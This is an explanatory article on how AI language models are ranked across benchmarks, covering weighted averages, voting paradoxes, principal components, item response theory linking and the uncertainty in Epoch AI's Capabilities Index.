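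GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 in seven domains and the same in the other three, so it dominates GPT-4. It therefore ranks higher under any set of positive weights, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. With equal weights, the lead is 30 points out of 100. It would be close to 70 points if nearly all the weight were on reasoning about new problems, and close to zero if nearly all the weight were on speed.

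These models are both from OpenAI and are two years apart. A model is much less likely to dominate a rival's current model. If two equally good models took ten unrelated tests and luck alone decided each one, the chance that either would win all ten is about 1 in 500. A longer list of tests gives the weaker model more chances to win at least one, and measurement error alone can produce such a win. Testers can allow for error by ignoring differences too small to measure reliably. If no model dominates even then, they can report the weights for which each model leads. For example, A leads B if coding counts for more than 36.5% of the total and the other two tests share the rest equally.

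### Averages in use

Hendrycks and colleagues gave each domain a weight of 10% to reward breadth. Equal weights are simple and hard to manipulate after the fact. Like the categories of GPT-3's tests, though, they still reflect a judgement, in this case that speed at simple tasks counts as much as mathematics. The list of domains comes from the theory of human cognition, which can't be used to determine how much each one should matter in an AI system.

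The choice of maximum also has a large effect. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, so a later model can't score higher in those subjects, even if it proves new theorems. This suits the scale's purpose, which is to measure the distance to a well-educated adult. But two developers whose models have both passed that level in mathematics would tie in that subject, however far apart their models were.

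Another widely used average is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The company combines several evaluations into one score and revises the selection from time to time. A revision changes the scores of existing models and may change their order. For example, if a second version of the three-test average for A and B adds a test on long documents, and A scores 70% on it and B 60%, A's average rises from 60% to 62.5% and B's falls from 61% to 60.75%. B then leads on the first version and A on the second. Comparing A's new average with B's old one would mix the difference between the models with the effect of the revision.

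Adding more tests to an average doesn't necessarily make the ranking more stable. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims to the best results, grants that averaging over more tests would steady a ranking if each test gave independent evidence. But tests within a benchmark often share data sources, design choices and scoring methods, so a new test may largely repeat an old one. It then mainly increases the weight of a skill the average already covers, as splitting the coding test did.

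The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, averaged six benchmarks. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found that two of them, the exam questions of MMLU-Pro and a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, ranked 4,576 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. (A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.) The average therefore counted nearly the same information twice. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro, the leading model fell to fourth place.

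Another test used 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks. When all possible sets were equally likely, the leader changed in 38% of the draws, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights stayed close to equal, the leader still changed in 12% of the draws. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

These models are not today's strongest, and first place is easy to lose among thousands of models when many have similar scores. The top group was more stable than the top position, with nine of the ten best models staying in the top ten after MMLU-Pro was removed. The experiment is good evidence against reading much into one model's narrow lead, but weaker evidence against using an average to identify a leading group.

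Other rankings are less stable. *ReLE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for Chinese language models, compares weightings that favour general, professional or reasoning skills. By its measure, 197 of 304 models changed rank significantly. The paper notes that some movement is mathematically inevitable when a benchmark covers several skills, but it reports more than in traditional benchmarks.

### Counting wins instead of points

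If points on different tests aren't comparable, one can instead count how many tests each model wins. Developers invite this when they announce new models. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, mentions that Google released Gemini 3 with a table showing it ahead on nineteen benchmarks.

Under majority rule, one model beats another if it scores higher on more of the tests. B beats A by two tests to one. Majority rule needs no common scale, but it ignores margins, so a model can win two tests by a tenth of a point, lose the third by 40 points, and still beat the other model. The result also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. If they split the coding test in two, B's victory becomes a draw.

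With three or more models, majority rule may not produce a leader. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a Stanford project that tested language models on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. The paper compares three models on formal logic by accuracy, response time and output length, counting faster and shorter answers as better.

| Measure | Best | Second | Third |
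|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Length of output | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two measures out of three, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Comparing the models by majority therefore produces a circle in which each model loses to one of the others. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But accuracy and speed tend to conflict, because larger models are often more accurate and slower. Circles may be rarer when every measure tests capability.

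Gordienko and colleagues also identified conditions that rule out circles. One is that the models can be arranged in a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it. This held for every subject in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they examined. A benchmark's operators can check for this condition before they rely on majority rule.

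Another way to use wins is to give each model a win rate, its share of wins against all opponents on all tasks. Win rates always produce a ranking, but adding a new model can change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024) show this in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* by adding a fourth model, W, to a comparison of three models, X, Y and Z, on nine tasks.

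| Number of tasks | Order before W joins | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

X and Y tie for first among three models, with ten pairwise victories each across nine tasks. Then a fourth model, W, joins. The order of the original three stays the same on every task, but Y beats W on all nine tasks and X beats it on only six, so Y now has 19 victories and X has 16. A developer could exploit this by entering a weak model that its own main model beats more often than the rival model does.

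Gordienko and colleagues ranked models on world history by their average rank on accuracy, speed and length. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already in the ranking, Claude 3 Opus fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had beaten. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

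These problems are instances of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting in 1950. Zhang and Hardt apply it to benchmarks by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. When there are at least three models, no rule that uses only the rankings on each task can satisfy all of these conditions:

- No single task determines the overall ranking by itself.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
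- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models took part.
- The rule produces a consistent ranking for every possible combination of results.

Majority rule can produce a circle, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so it doesn't always give a ranking. With win rates, adding a new model can change the order of the others. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, because an average uses the size of each difference as well as the order. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But averaging assumes that points on different tests are comparable.

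Zhang and Hardt also measured how easily averages change. They calculated the effect of replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers. This pulls the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight in the average. They then searched for the combination of replacements that changed the overall ranking most.

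The study compared each benchmark's diversity, meaning how much its tasks disagreed about the order of the models, with how far its ranking could be disturbed. Among the 28 models on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly agreed, the largest change in rank was about nine places. Among the top 100 models on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tasks disagreed much more, one model moved about 85 places. Even when at least half of every answer key had to stay intact, a model on that leaderboard could still move about 45 places. An optimiser searched for these worst cases, so they show how far a ranking can move, not how far it usually does.

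The correlation between task diversity and ranking instability was 0.96 for averages. Some correlation is unavoidable, because when every task ranks the models in the same order, changing the weights can't change the overall ranking. But this is a problem for measuring general capability with a broad set of tasks, since more varied tasks better represent what models can do but may also make the ranking depend more on the weights.

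### How much one number can hold

Scores on different tests often rise and fall together, and when they do, the weights used to combine them hardly matter. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks from different fields agreed nearly as well as benchmarks from the same field. This agreement is one reason Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single estimate of each model's capability.

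Sha and Zhao derived a formula for how well one number can represent two benchmarks. If the correlation between the benchmarks is ρ, and the total gives both a positive weight, the total's correlation with at least one of them can't exceed

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

The correlation between two benchmarks limits how strongly a single total can correlate with both. Weighting their standardized scores equally reaches this limit. If the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73, the limit is about 0.93, so the total can represent both well. If they are uncorrelated, the limit falls to 0.71. At a correlation of −0.64, it is only 0.42, and the equally weighted total is a poor guide to either benchmark.

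Epoch AI examined many benchmarks at once with principal components analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The weights come from the data and show which combination best separates the models, not which tasks matter most.

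The first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive, and the largest were fairly similar, so it resembles a plain average. Epoch AI interprets it as general capability. Epoch AI compared the remaining components with components of random data of the same shape to judge whether they were meaningful. The second was on the border of statistical significance, and the rest looked like noise.

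The second component gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer, does simulated office work or plays the factory-building game Factorio. Its weights were negative for questions about videos and for very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest, including GPT-5, all came from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness".

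Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from the five most similar models. This is a standard technique, but it may make the scores look more orderly than complete data would. The analysis also can't show why the first component is so large. Epoch AI considers two explanations. In what it calls the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on all of them at once.

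If the deep explanation is right, a model that leads on existing benchmarks will probably also lead on tasks nobody has tested. If the contingent explanation is right, it will lead only in the fields its developer has worked on, and a rival could overtake it in one of them by investing there. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. A good test would be whether general capability predicts scores on a truly unusual benchmark, but outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

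### Agreement overall, disagreement at the top

Scores can be highly correlated across all models and still rank different current models first. Suppose two developers, P and Q, each release three models over four years.

| Year | Developer | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | P | 20 | 15 |
| 2022 | Q | 15 | 20 |
| 2024 | P | 50 | 45 |
| 2024 | Q | 45 | 50 |
| 2026 | P | 80 | 75 |
| 2026 | Q | 75 | 80 |

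The rank correlation between the coding and mathematics tests is 0.83, higher than Epoch AI's median, yet P leads in coding and Q in mathematics every year. The correlation is high because every 2026 model beats every 2024 model, and every 2024 model beats every 2022 model, on both tests. This progress over time doesn't show which 2026 model is better. If the tests are weighted equally, P and Q tie. Otherwise, the leader is whichever does better on the test with more weight.

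Real benchmarks show the same effect. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Nearly any test would rank models so far apart in the same order. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* cites METR's results and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as cases in which correlations are high although current models differ. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, and different benchmarks may rank models from such a short period differently.

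Sha and Zhao found a more extreme case. Scores in mathematics and on MuSR, a reasoning test, had a correlation of about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, but −0.64 among 188 mostly well-known models. Much of the reversal comes from the different mix of model sizes in the two groups, since larger models tend to do better on both tests. After allowing for size, Sha and Zhao still found a negative relationship among the 188 models, perhaps because of how people had selected or trained them. They warn that this relationship is specific to that group.

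They also estimated in how many independent directions the six scores varied at different levels of performance. The estimate is 1 if a single component explains all the variation, and 2 if two components explain half each. It was 1.4 for fairly strong models and about 2.5 for the strongest, so a single number described the strongest models less well than those just below them. Sha and Zhao suggest that the top developers trained their models differently, some emphasising reasoning and others knowledge or following instructions.

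### Developers' lasting strengths

If differences between the top models were mostly noise, they would change direction from one release to the next, and averaging over several releases would remove them. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested whether developers have lasting strengths, using LM Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026. These ratings come from people's votes.

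At each date, the study compared the ratings of every developer's highest-rated model in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each category, it calculated an expected rating from the developer's overall strength and the general level of ratings in that category. Suppose the average rating is 1,350, a developer's model is 50 points above that average overall, and coding ratings are generally 20 points above it. The model's expected coding rating is then 1,420, and if its actual rating is 1,440, the developer has a relative strength of 20 points in coding.

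Of 104 developer-category pairs, 29 kept the same sign in every quarter, meaning the developer was always relatively strong or always relatively weak there. For example, Cohere was consistently strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was consistently weak in English relative to its other categories. If coin tosses had decided the signs, a pair would keep the same sign for eleven quarters about once in a thousand times. But coin tosses are too weak a test, because the signs in different quarters may not be independent. The same model may remain a developer's best for several quarters, and its successor may inherit its strengths. The 29 pairs are good evidence that some strengths last, but most pairs changed sign at least once.

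Developers tend to have the same strengths from one model to the next, so each has a predictable interest in how the scores are weighted. Google's and Meta's models, for instance, were relatively strong in creative writing and multi-turn conversation, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. If this pattern continued, giving coding more weight would put both companies' next models at a disadvantage.

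These relative strengths grew at first and later shrank. Developers also tended to improve most where they were furthest behind. For every additional 10 points by which a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model gained about 4.8 points more there. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model also fell by 53%, averaged across categories. When the top models are closer overall, smaller differences in relative strengths can change which one ranks first.

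A lasting strength on LM Arena does not prove a lasting difference in ability, because the ratings reflect what people prefer, which can differ from what a model can do. The categories can also overlap, since one conversation may be long, in English and about coding.

### A profile instead of a total

If a single score leaves out too much, evaluators can report a profile of abilities instead. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) introduced a method for this called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

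ADeLe starts by rating each question on 18 kinds of demand, such as attention, reasoning, knowledge and how unusual the task is, using written guidelines. Levels run from 0, where the demand is negligible, to 5+, which covers anything beyond the hardest level that the guidelines describe. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version covers 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks.

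A model then answers the questions, and evaluators plot its success rate against the level of each demand. Success normally falls as the demand rises. For each of the 18 demands, the curve gives an estimate of how much the model can handle, and these estimates form the model's profile. Because the levels describe the questions, a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the tests, whereas adding a weak model can change the other models' win rates.

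ADeLe also avoids some of the problems caused by misleading benchmark names. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that benchmarks often test abilities they were not designed to test. Two tests described as measuring reasoning may require very different levels of it, which helps explain why studies reach different conclusions about whether AI can reason. A score of 60% counts the same in an average whether the test is easy or hard, but ADeLe produces a different ability estimate in each case.

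The profiles can predict whether a model will succeed at a new task, so they can also show who is ahead for a particular job, with the job's demands taking the place of the weights. Suppose P can handle level 4 in knowledge and level 3 in reasoning, and Q can handle level 3 in knowledge and level 4 in reasoning. P is the better choice for a job that demands level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning, and Q is better if those demands are swapped.

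ADeLe still depends on people's choice of the 18 dimensions and the guidelines they wrote, and its questions cover only text. It may also separate very strong models poorly, because it groups together everything beyond the hardest level described. And with 18 dimensions, one model will seldom match or beat another on all of them. To say that one model is ahead in general, someone still has to decide how often each kind of job comes up.

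## Comparing models that took different tests

An average or a win rate can be used to compare two models only if both have taken the tests it is based on, and often they haven't. Developers choose which results to publish, independent testers have limited budgets, and a new benchmark may have no results for older models. If model A has taken only an easy test and model B only a hard one, A's higher percentage doesn't show that A is better.

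*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measured the gaps in models' published test results. The Stanford project, called HELM, chose 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular subject area and language, such as summarising English news articles. The average model had results on 17.9% of them, or fewer than three. This count was generous, because it included results from any later paper, under any test conditions. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no dataset in common in the papers that introduced them, and several other models had no public results.

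Researchers can deal with the gaps by running every model on every test, or by linking the tests through models that took several of them.

### Running every model on every test

Liang and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations and raised the average coverage of the core scenarios to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models prevented full coverage. They also gave every model the same prompts, each with five worked examples. Before that, two results on the same benchmark could come from very different tests. On HellaSwag, for example, T5's published score was measured after fine-tuning, while GPT-3's came from prompting alone. Changing the details of a few-shot prompt could move one model's accuracy on one scenario from 30% to 80%.

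Including 26 further scenarios for specific skills and risks, the project made 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The runs cost $38,001 in fees for commercial models and took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors for the open ones. A university could afford this in 2022, but every new model and every new test costs more. The testers also need access to every model. HELM left out Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher, two closed models that Liang and colleagues expected to be quite accurate.

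Even a complete table can't compare models that are very far apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is much more capable. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. A test separates models only when it is neither far too hard nor far too easy for them, so a comparison across several years has to combine different tests.

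### Linking tests through shared models

Suppose A has taken only the easy test and B only the hard one, but a third model, L, has taken both. L's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so we can place A and B on one scale. Examiners use a similar method, called item response theory, to compare students who answered different questions.

Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, apply the idea to benchmarks. They give each AI model a latent capability, a single number that nobody observes directly and that they infer from its scores. The equation is

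score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep. If they range from easy to hard, it is shallow.
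- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1.

If we know a test's difficulty and slope, we can rearrange the equation to find a model's capability from its score, p:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

The logarithm is the log-odds of the score. Suppose the easy test has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, and the hard test has a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 1.5.

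| Model | Test | Score | Log-odds | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Easy | 88% | 1.99 | 1 + 1.99 / 2 = 2.00 |
| B | Hard | 20% | −1.39 | 3 − 1.39 / 1.5 = 2.08 |

B leads by 0.08, although its percentage is 68 points lower. This lead depends on the difficulty of the hard test. If the true difficulty is 2.8 instead of 3, B's capability falls to 1.88 and A leads by 0.12. The two models tie when the difficulty is about 2.92.

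We have to estimate the hard test's difficulty from L's scores. If L scores 95% on the easy test, its capability is 1 + 2.94 / 2, or 2.47. If it then scores 31% on the hard test, the estimated difficulty is 3.01, close to the value in the example. If it scores 38%, the estimate is 2.80. A seven-point difference in L's score on the hard test is therefore enough to change whether A or B is ahead.

An even smaller change on the easy test has the same effect. If L scores 93% there instead of 95%, and still 31% on the hard test, the difficulty of the hard test falls to 2.83 and A leads again. Near the top of a test, a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in estimated capability, so a nearly saturated benchmark makes a poor link. In practice, researchers use many linking models, so an error in one matters less.

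### Fitting all the models at once

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the 6,802 scores a complete table would hold. A program estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes from these scores by searching for the values that minimized the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and real scores. It also applied a small penalty to large values to discourage extreme estimates where there was little data.

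The researchers left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models provide few links and their estimates rest on little evidence. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates stayed similar, but more models had surprisingly high or low capability estimates.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do the predicted scores. If we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope, the predictions don't change either. The researchers fixed the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

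On that scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. We can compare gaps between these values, so o1-mini, at 2.16, is slightly more than halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. But we can't say that GPT-5 is 66% more capable than GPT-4, because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

Whether equal gaps mean equal progress depends on the assumed curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it predicted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. The straight line corresponds to percentages and the S-shaped curve to log-odds, so the linking method doesn't settle which scale to use, a choice that also affected averages.

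### How well one number predicts performance

Ho and colleagues checked their estimates against METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The researchers fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measurements, and then used the line to predict the time horizons of the rest.

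The predictions had an R² of 0.85, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than guessing the average every time. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75 on their own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, which makes a high figure much easier to get. The combined estimate is therefore more informative than a typical single benchmark. The check is weaker evidence about close comparisons, because it covers models of very different strength.

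A second check is whether a model's capability predicts its score on each benchmark. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² was 0.81, but a single number doesn't capture some differences between models. For example, on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images, which fits the "Claudiness" that Epoch AI found with principal components analysis.

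Specialised models are especially hard to compare when scores are missing. Suppose P and Q both have a true average capability of 2.0. P performs like a 2.2 model on code and a 1.8 model on images, and Q does the reverse. If P is tested on both and Q only on code, P's estimate is about 2.0 and Q's is 1.8. P appears to lead by 0.2 because nobody tested Q on images. In the data that Ho and colleagues used, the ten best models were all within about 0.2 of each other.

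They also looked for signs that developers had optimised their models for well-known benchmarks. They estimated every model's capability twice, first from benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported, then from benchmarks that none had. The estimates were 0.12 higher on average with the reported benchmarks. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size, so the result wasn't statistically significant. But a real effect of this size would have been hard to confirm with only 9 reported and 10 unreported benchmarks. The 0.12 is also an average over all models, so if one developer optimises for benchmarks more than another, the effect on the gap between them could be larger.

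### What can go wrong with linked scores

The equation assumes that one number describes each model. It also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, although guessing and mistakes in answer keys narrow the real range.

Most models score close to zero on a very hard new benchmark, where the curve is almost flat, so a score of 1% is compatible with many levels of difficulty. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. This error favours models whose results come mainly from those benchmarks. B's lead over A disappeared when the difficulty of the hard test turned out to be 2.8 instead of 3. New models may gain over older ones in the same way, because testers tend to run them on new benchmarks. The error has less effect on a comparison between two models that both took the new benchmark, because it raises both models'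 estimates.

As with plain averages, splitting a benchmark in two changes the result, because the same questions then count about twice as much. Ho and colleagues could avoid this by using the result on each question instead of one total per benchmark. Each of MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions would then count as one piece of evidence, however the questions were grouped. But many benchmarks have no public results for individual questions, so the comparison would lose many of the tests that link older models to newer ones.

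### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's regularly updated version of this method. Epoch AI says that the index uses 41 benchmarks and that Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper behind it, but describes the index as its own independent product.

Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The conversion is

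ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_S) / (C_G − C_S)

where C_S is the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and C_G is that of GPT-5. In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81, and GPT-5 has 2.65. With those values, o3's capability of 2.51 becomes an ECI of 146.7. A later table, fitted to more data, gives o3 an ECI of 147.3.

An ECI value is easier to understand as a set of expected scores. In Epoch AI's data on interpreting the index, GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142, solved 78% of the problems in a mock school mathematics competition and 19% of those in FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, whose ECI is three points lower, solved 8% of FrontierMath. At a much higher ECI, FrontierMath could still separate the models, but the competition problems would not.

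A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to enter the index. Some results come from developers' own reports, which may be selective, so Epoch AI also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. It also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which partly make up for describing each model with a single number. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160.

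Each new edition refits all the data, so a model's value can change even if the model hasn't. GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 142.0 in the data on interpreting the index but 145.6 in a table of models released up to May 2026. GPT-5 is fixed at 150 in both editions, so its lead over GPT-5 mini is 8 points in the first and 4.4 in the second. ECI values from different editions therefore shouldn't be compared.

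Values from two versions of the index also aren't comparable if the versions share too few results. According to *Epoch AI*, a web page profiling the institute, Anthropic has an internal version with about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the two sets of tests, so the internal version's values aren't comparable with the public ones.

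### Which leads are larger than the error

The table lists some of the values that Epoch AI published for models released up to May 2026, with their uncertainty intervals.

| Model | Developer | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 158.2 | 155.4 to 165.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
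| Muse Spark | Meta | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 144.7 | 141.7 to 151.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by less than 3 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by about 3, but its interval is almost 12 points wide. The intervals therefore don't show that any of these companies was ahead. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval also overlaps with that of GPT-5, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. Claude Opus 4.1 is the only model in the table whose interval is entirely below GPT-5.5 Pro's.

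But overlapping intervals don't show that two models are equal either. Each interval describes the uncertainty about one model, while a lead is a difference between two. If the same error raises both estimates by 4 points, the difference between them stays the same. Statisticians calculate the standard error of a difference, its typical error, as

s_(A−B) = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the standard errors of the two estimates, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose A has an ECI of 159 and B has 156, each with a standard error of 3. Their 95% intervals are roughly 153 to 165 and 150 to 162, which mostly overlap. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.2, and the 3-point lead is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 1.3, and the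 lead is significant.

Errors in the ECI are probably correlated, because the leading models take many of the same benchmarks. If the index overestimates the difficulty of FrontierMath, it overestimates every model that did well there. In the published table, every upper limit from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro is between 7.6 and 8.6 points above the estimate, which suggests a shared source of uncertainty. To test whether model A leads model B, one would refit the index many times on random samples of the data and count how often A scored higher, which can't be worked out from their separate intervals.

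The intervals have also changed between editions. For o3, the May 2026 table gives 144.2 to 154.3. A later Epoch AI table, which labels its intervals as 90%, gives 145.3 to 148.5, less than a third as wide. Going from a 95% to a 90% interval would narrow the range by only about a sixth, so the data or the method must have changed as well.

The later table makes some differences clearer. Its intervals are 140.9 to 143.7 for o1, 142.6 to 147.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3. Each of these models set a record when it came out. Each interval overlaps with the next, but o1's lies entirely below o3's. In this case, the index clearly separates o1 from o3, which came two records later, but the gap between one record and the next might still be due to error.

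News reports rarely make this distinction. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that the model had taken first place on the ECI from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 to 160. The ranking was correct, but refitting can make a difference of more than one point. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models has averaged 8 points since January 2026, and a gap that large is much less likely to be an error.

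Epoch AI's web page *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the best score on the index had risen to 173 by late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had ranked second when Anthropic released it in February, but its score of 156 now placed it 37th of 240 models. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2* puts that model one point lower, tied for 44th place with eight others. The 17-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and the leader is far larger than the published intervals could explain. The one-point gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 separates them by seven places in the ranking but is almost no evidence of which is better.

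### A second index, and what agreement with it proves

When two groups build an index separately and get the same result, both indexes normally become more credible. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a capability scale to measure how fast the price of AI has fallen for models of equal quality. The scale covers 782 models and 64 benchmarks, with scores for fewer than 8% of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

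Zhu's equation is very similar to that of Ho and colleagues, but he links the tests differently. He first fits ten benchmarks, called anchors, that have results for models from both before and after July 2024. He then keeps the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else. This prevents a new benchmark with only a few scores from distorting the scale that connects older and newer models, but any defect in the anchors affects the whole scale.

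Across 504 models, Zhu's scale has a correlation of 0.93 with the ECI. He considers this the least informative kind of check he ran, because almost any competent measure of capability would pass it. His scale also has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date, so ranking models by release date alone, newest first, would agree with his scale almost as well as the ECI does. Both indices also use benchmark scores that Epoch AI collected, so an error in those scores could affect both.

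A stricter comparison gave worse results. Zhu had results on individual questions for five benchmarks, and he estimated capability from each one separately. The median rank correlation with his overall scale was 0.73, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.10, so a model's position on the overall scale barely predicts how well it solves them.

Zhu also tested how much the scale depends on its anchors. Six of the nine anchors he could check behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. When he removed all six and refitted the scale, the order of the models hardly changed (the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.998). But his estimate of the price of additional capability fell by about half, and his estimate of the yearly decline in AI prices, taking the capability estimates at face value, went from 59%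 to 32%. Both calculations used the same models and prices, so the change came from the distances between models on the scale.

A correlation between rankings can't detect such a change. If three models score 150, 155 and 160 on one index and 150, 159 and 160 on another, the rankings agree perfectly, but the leader is 5 points ahead on the first index and 1 point ahead on the second. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings doesn't justify claims about "levels or increments", and a score lead is an increment.

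## Expressing a lead in months

A time lead avoids part of the problem with increments, because it depends only on the order of the scores and on the calendar. If P first scores 70 on a benchmark in January and Q first scores 70 in June, P was five months ahead at that level. Converting the scores to log-odds or stretching the top of the scale changes the number assigned to that level, but not the dates when P and Q reached it. A month is also the same length on every benchmark, so researchers can average lags from tests whose points aren't comparable.

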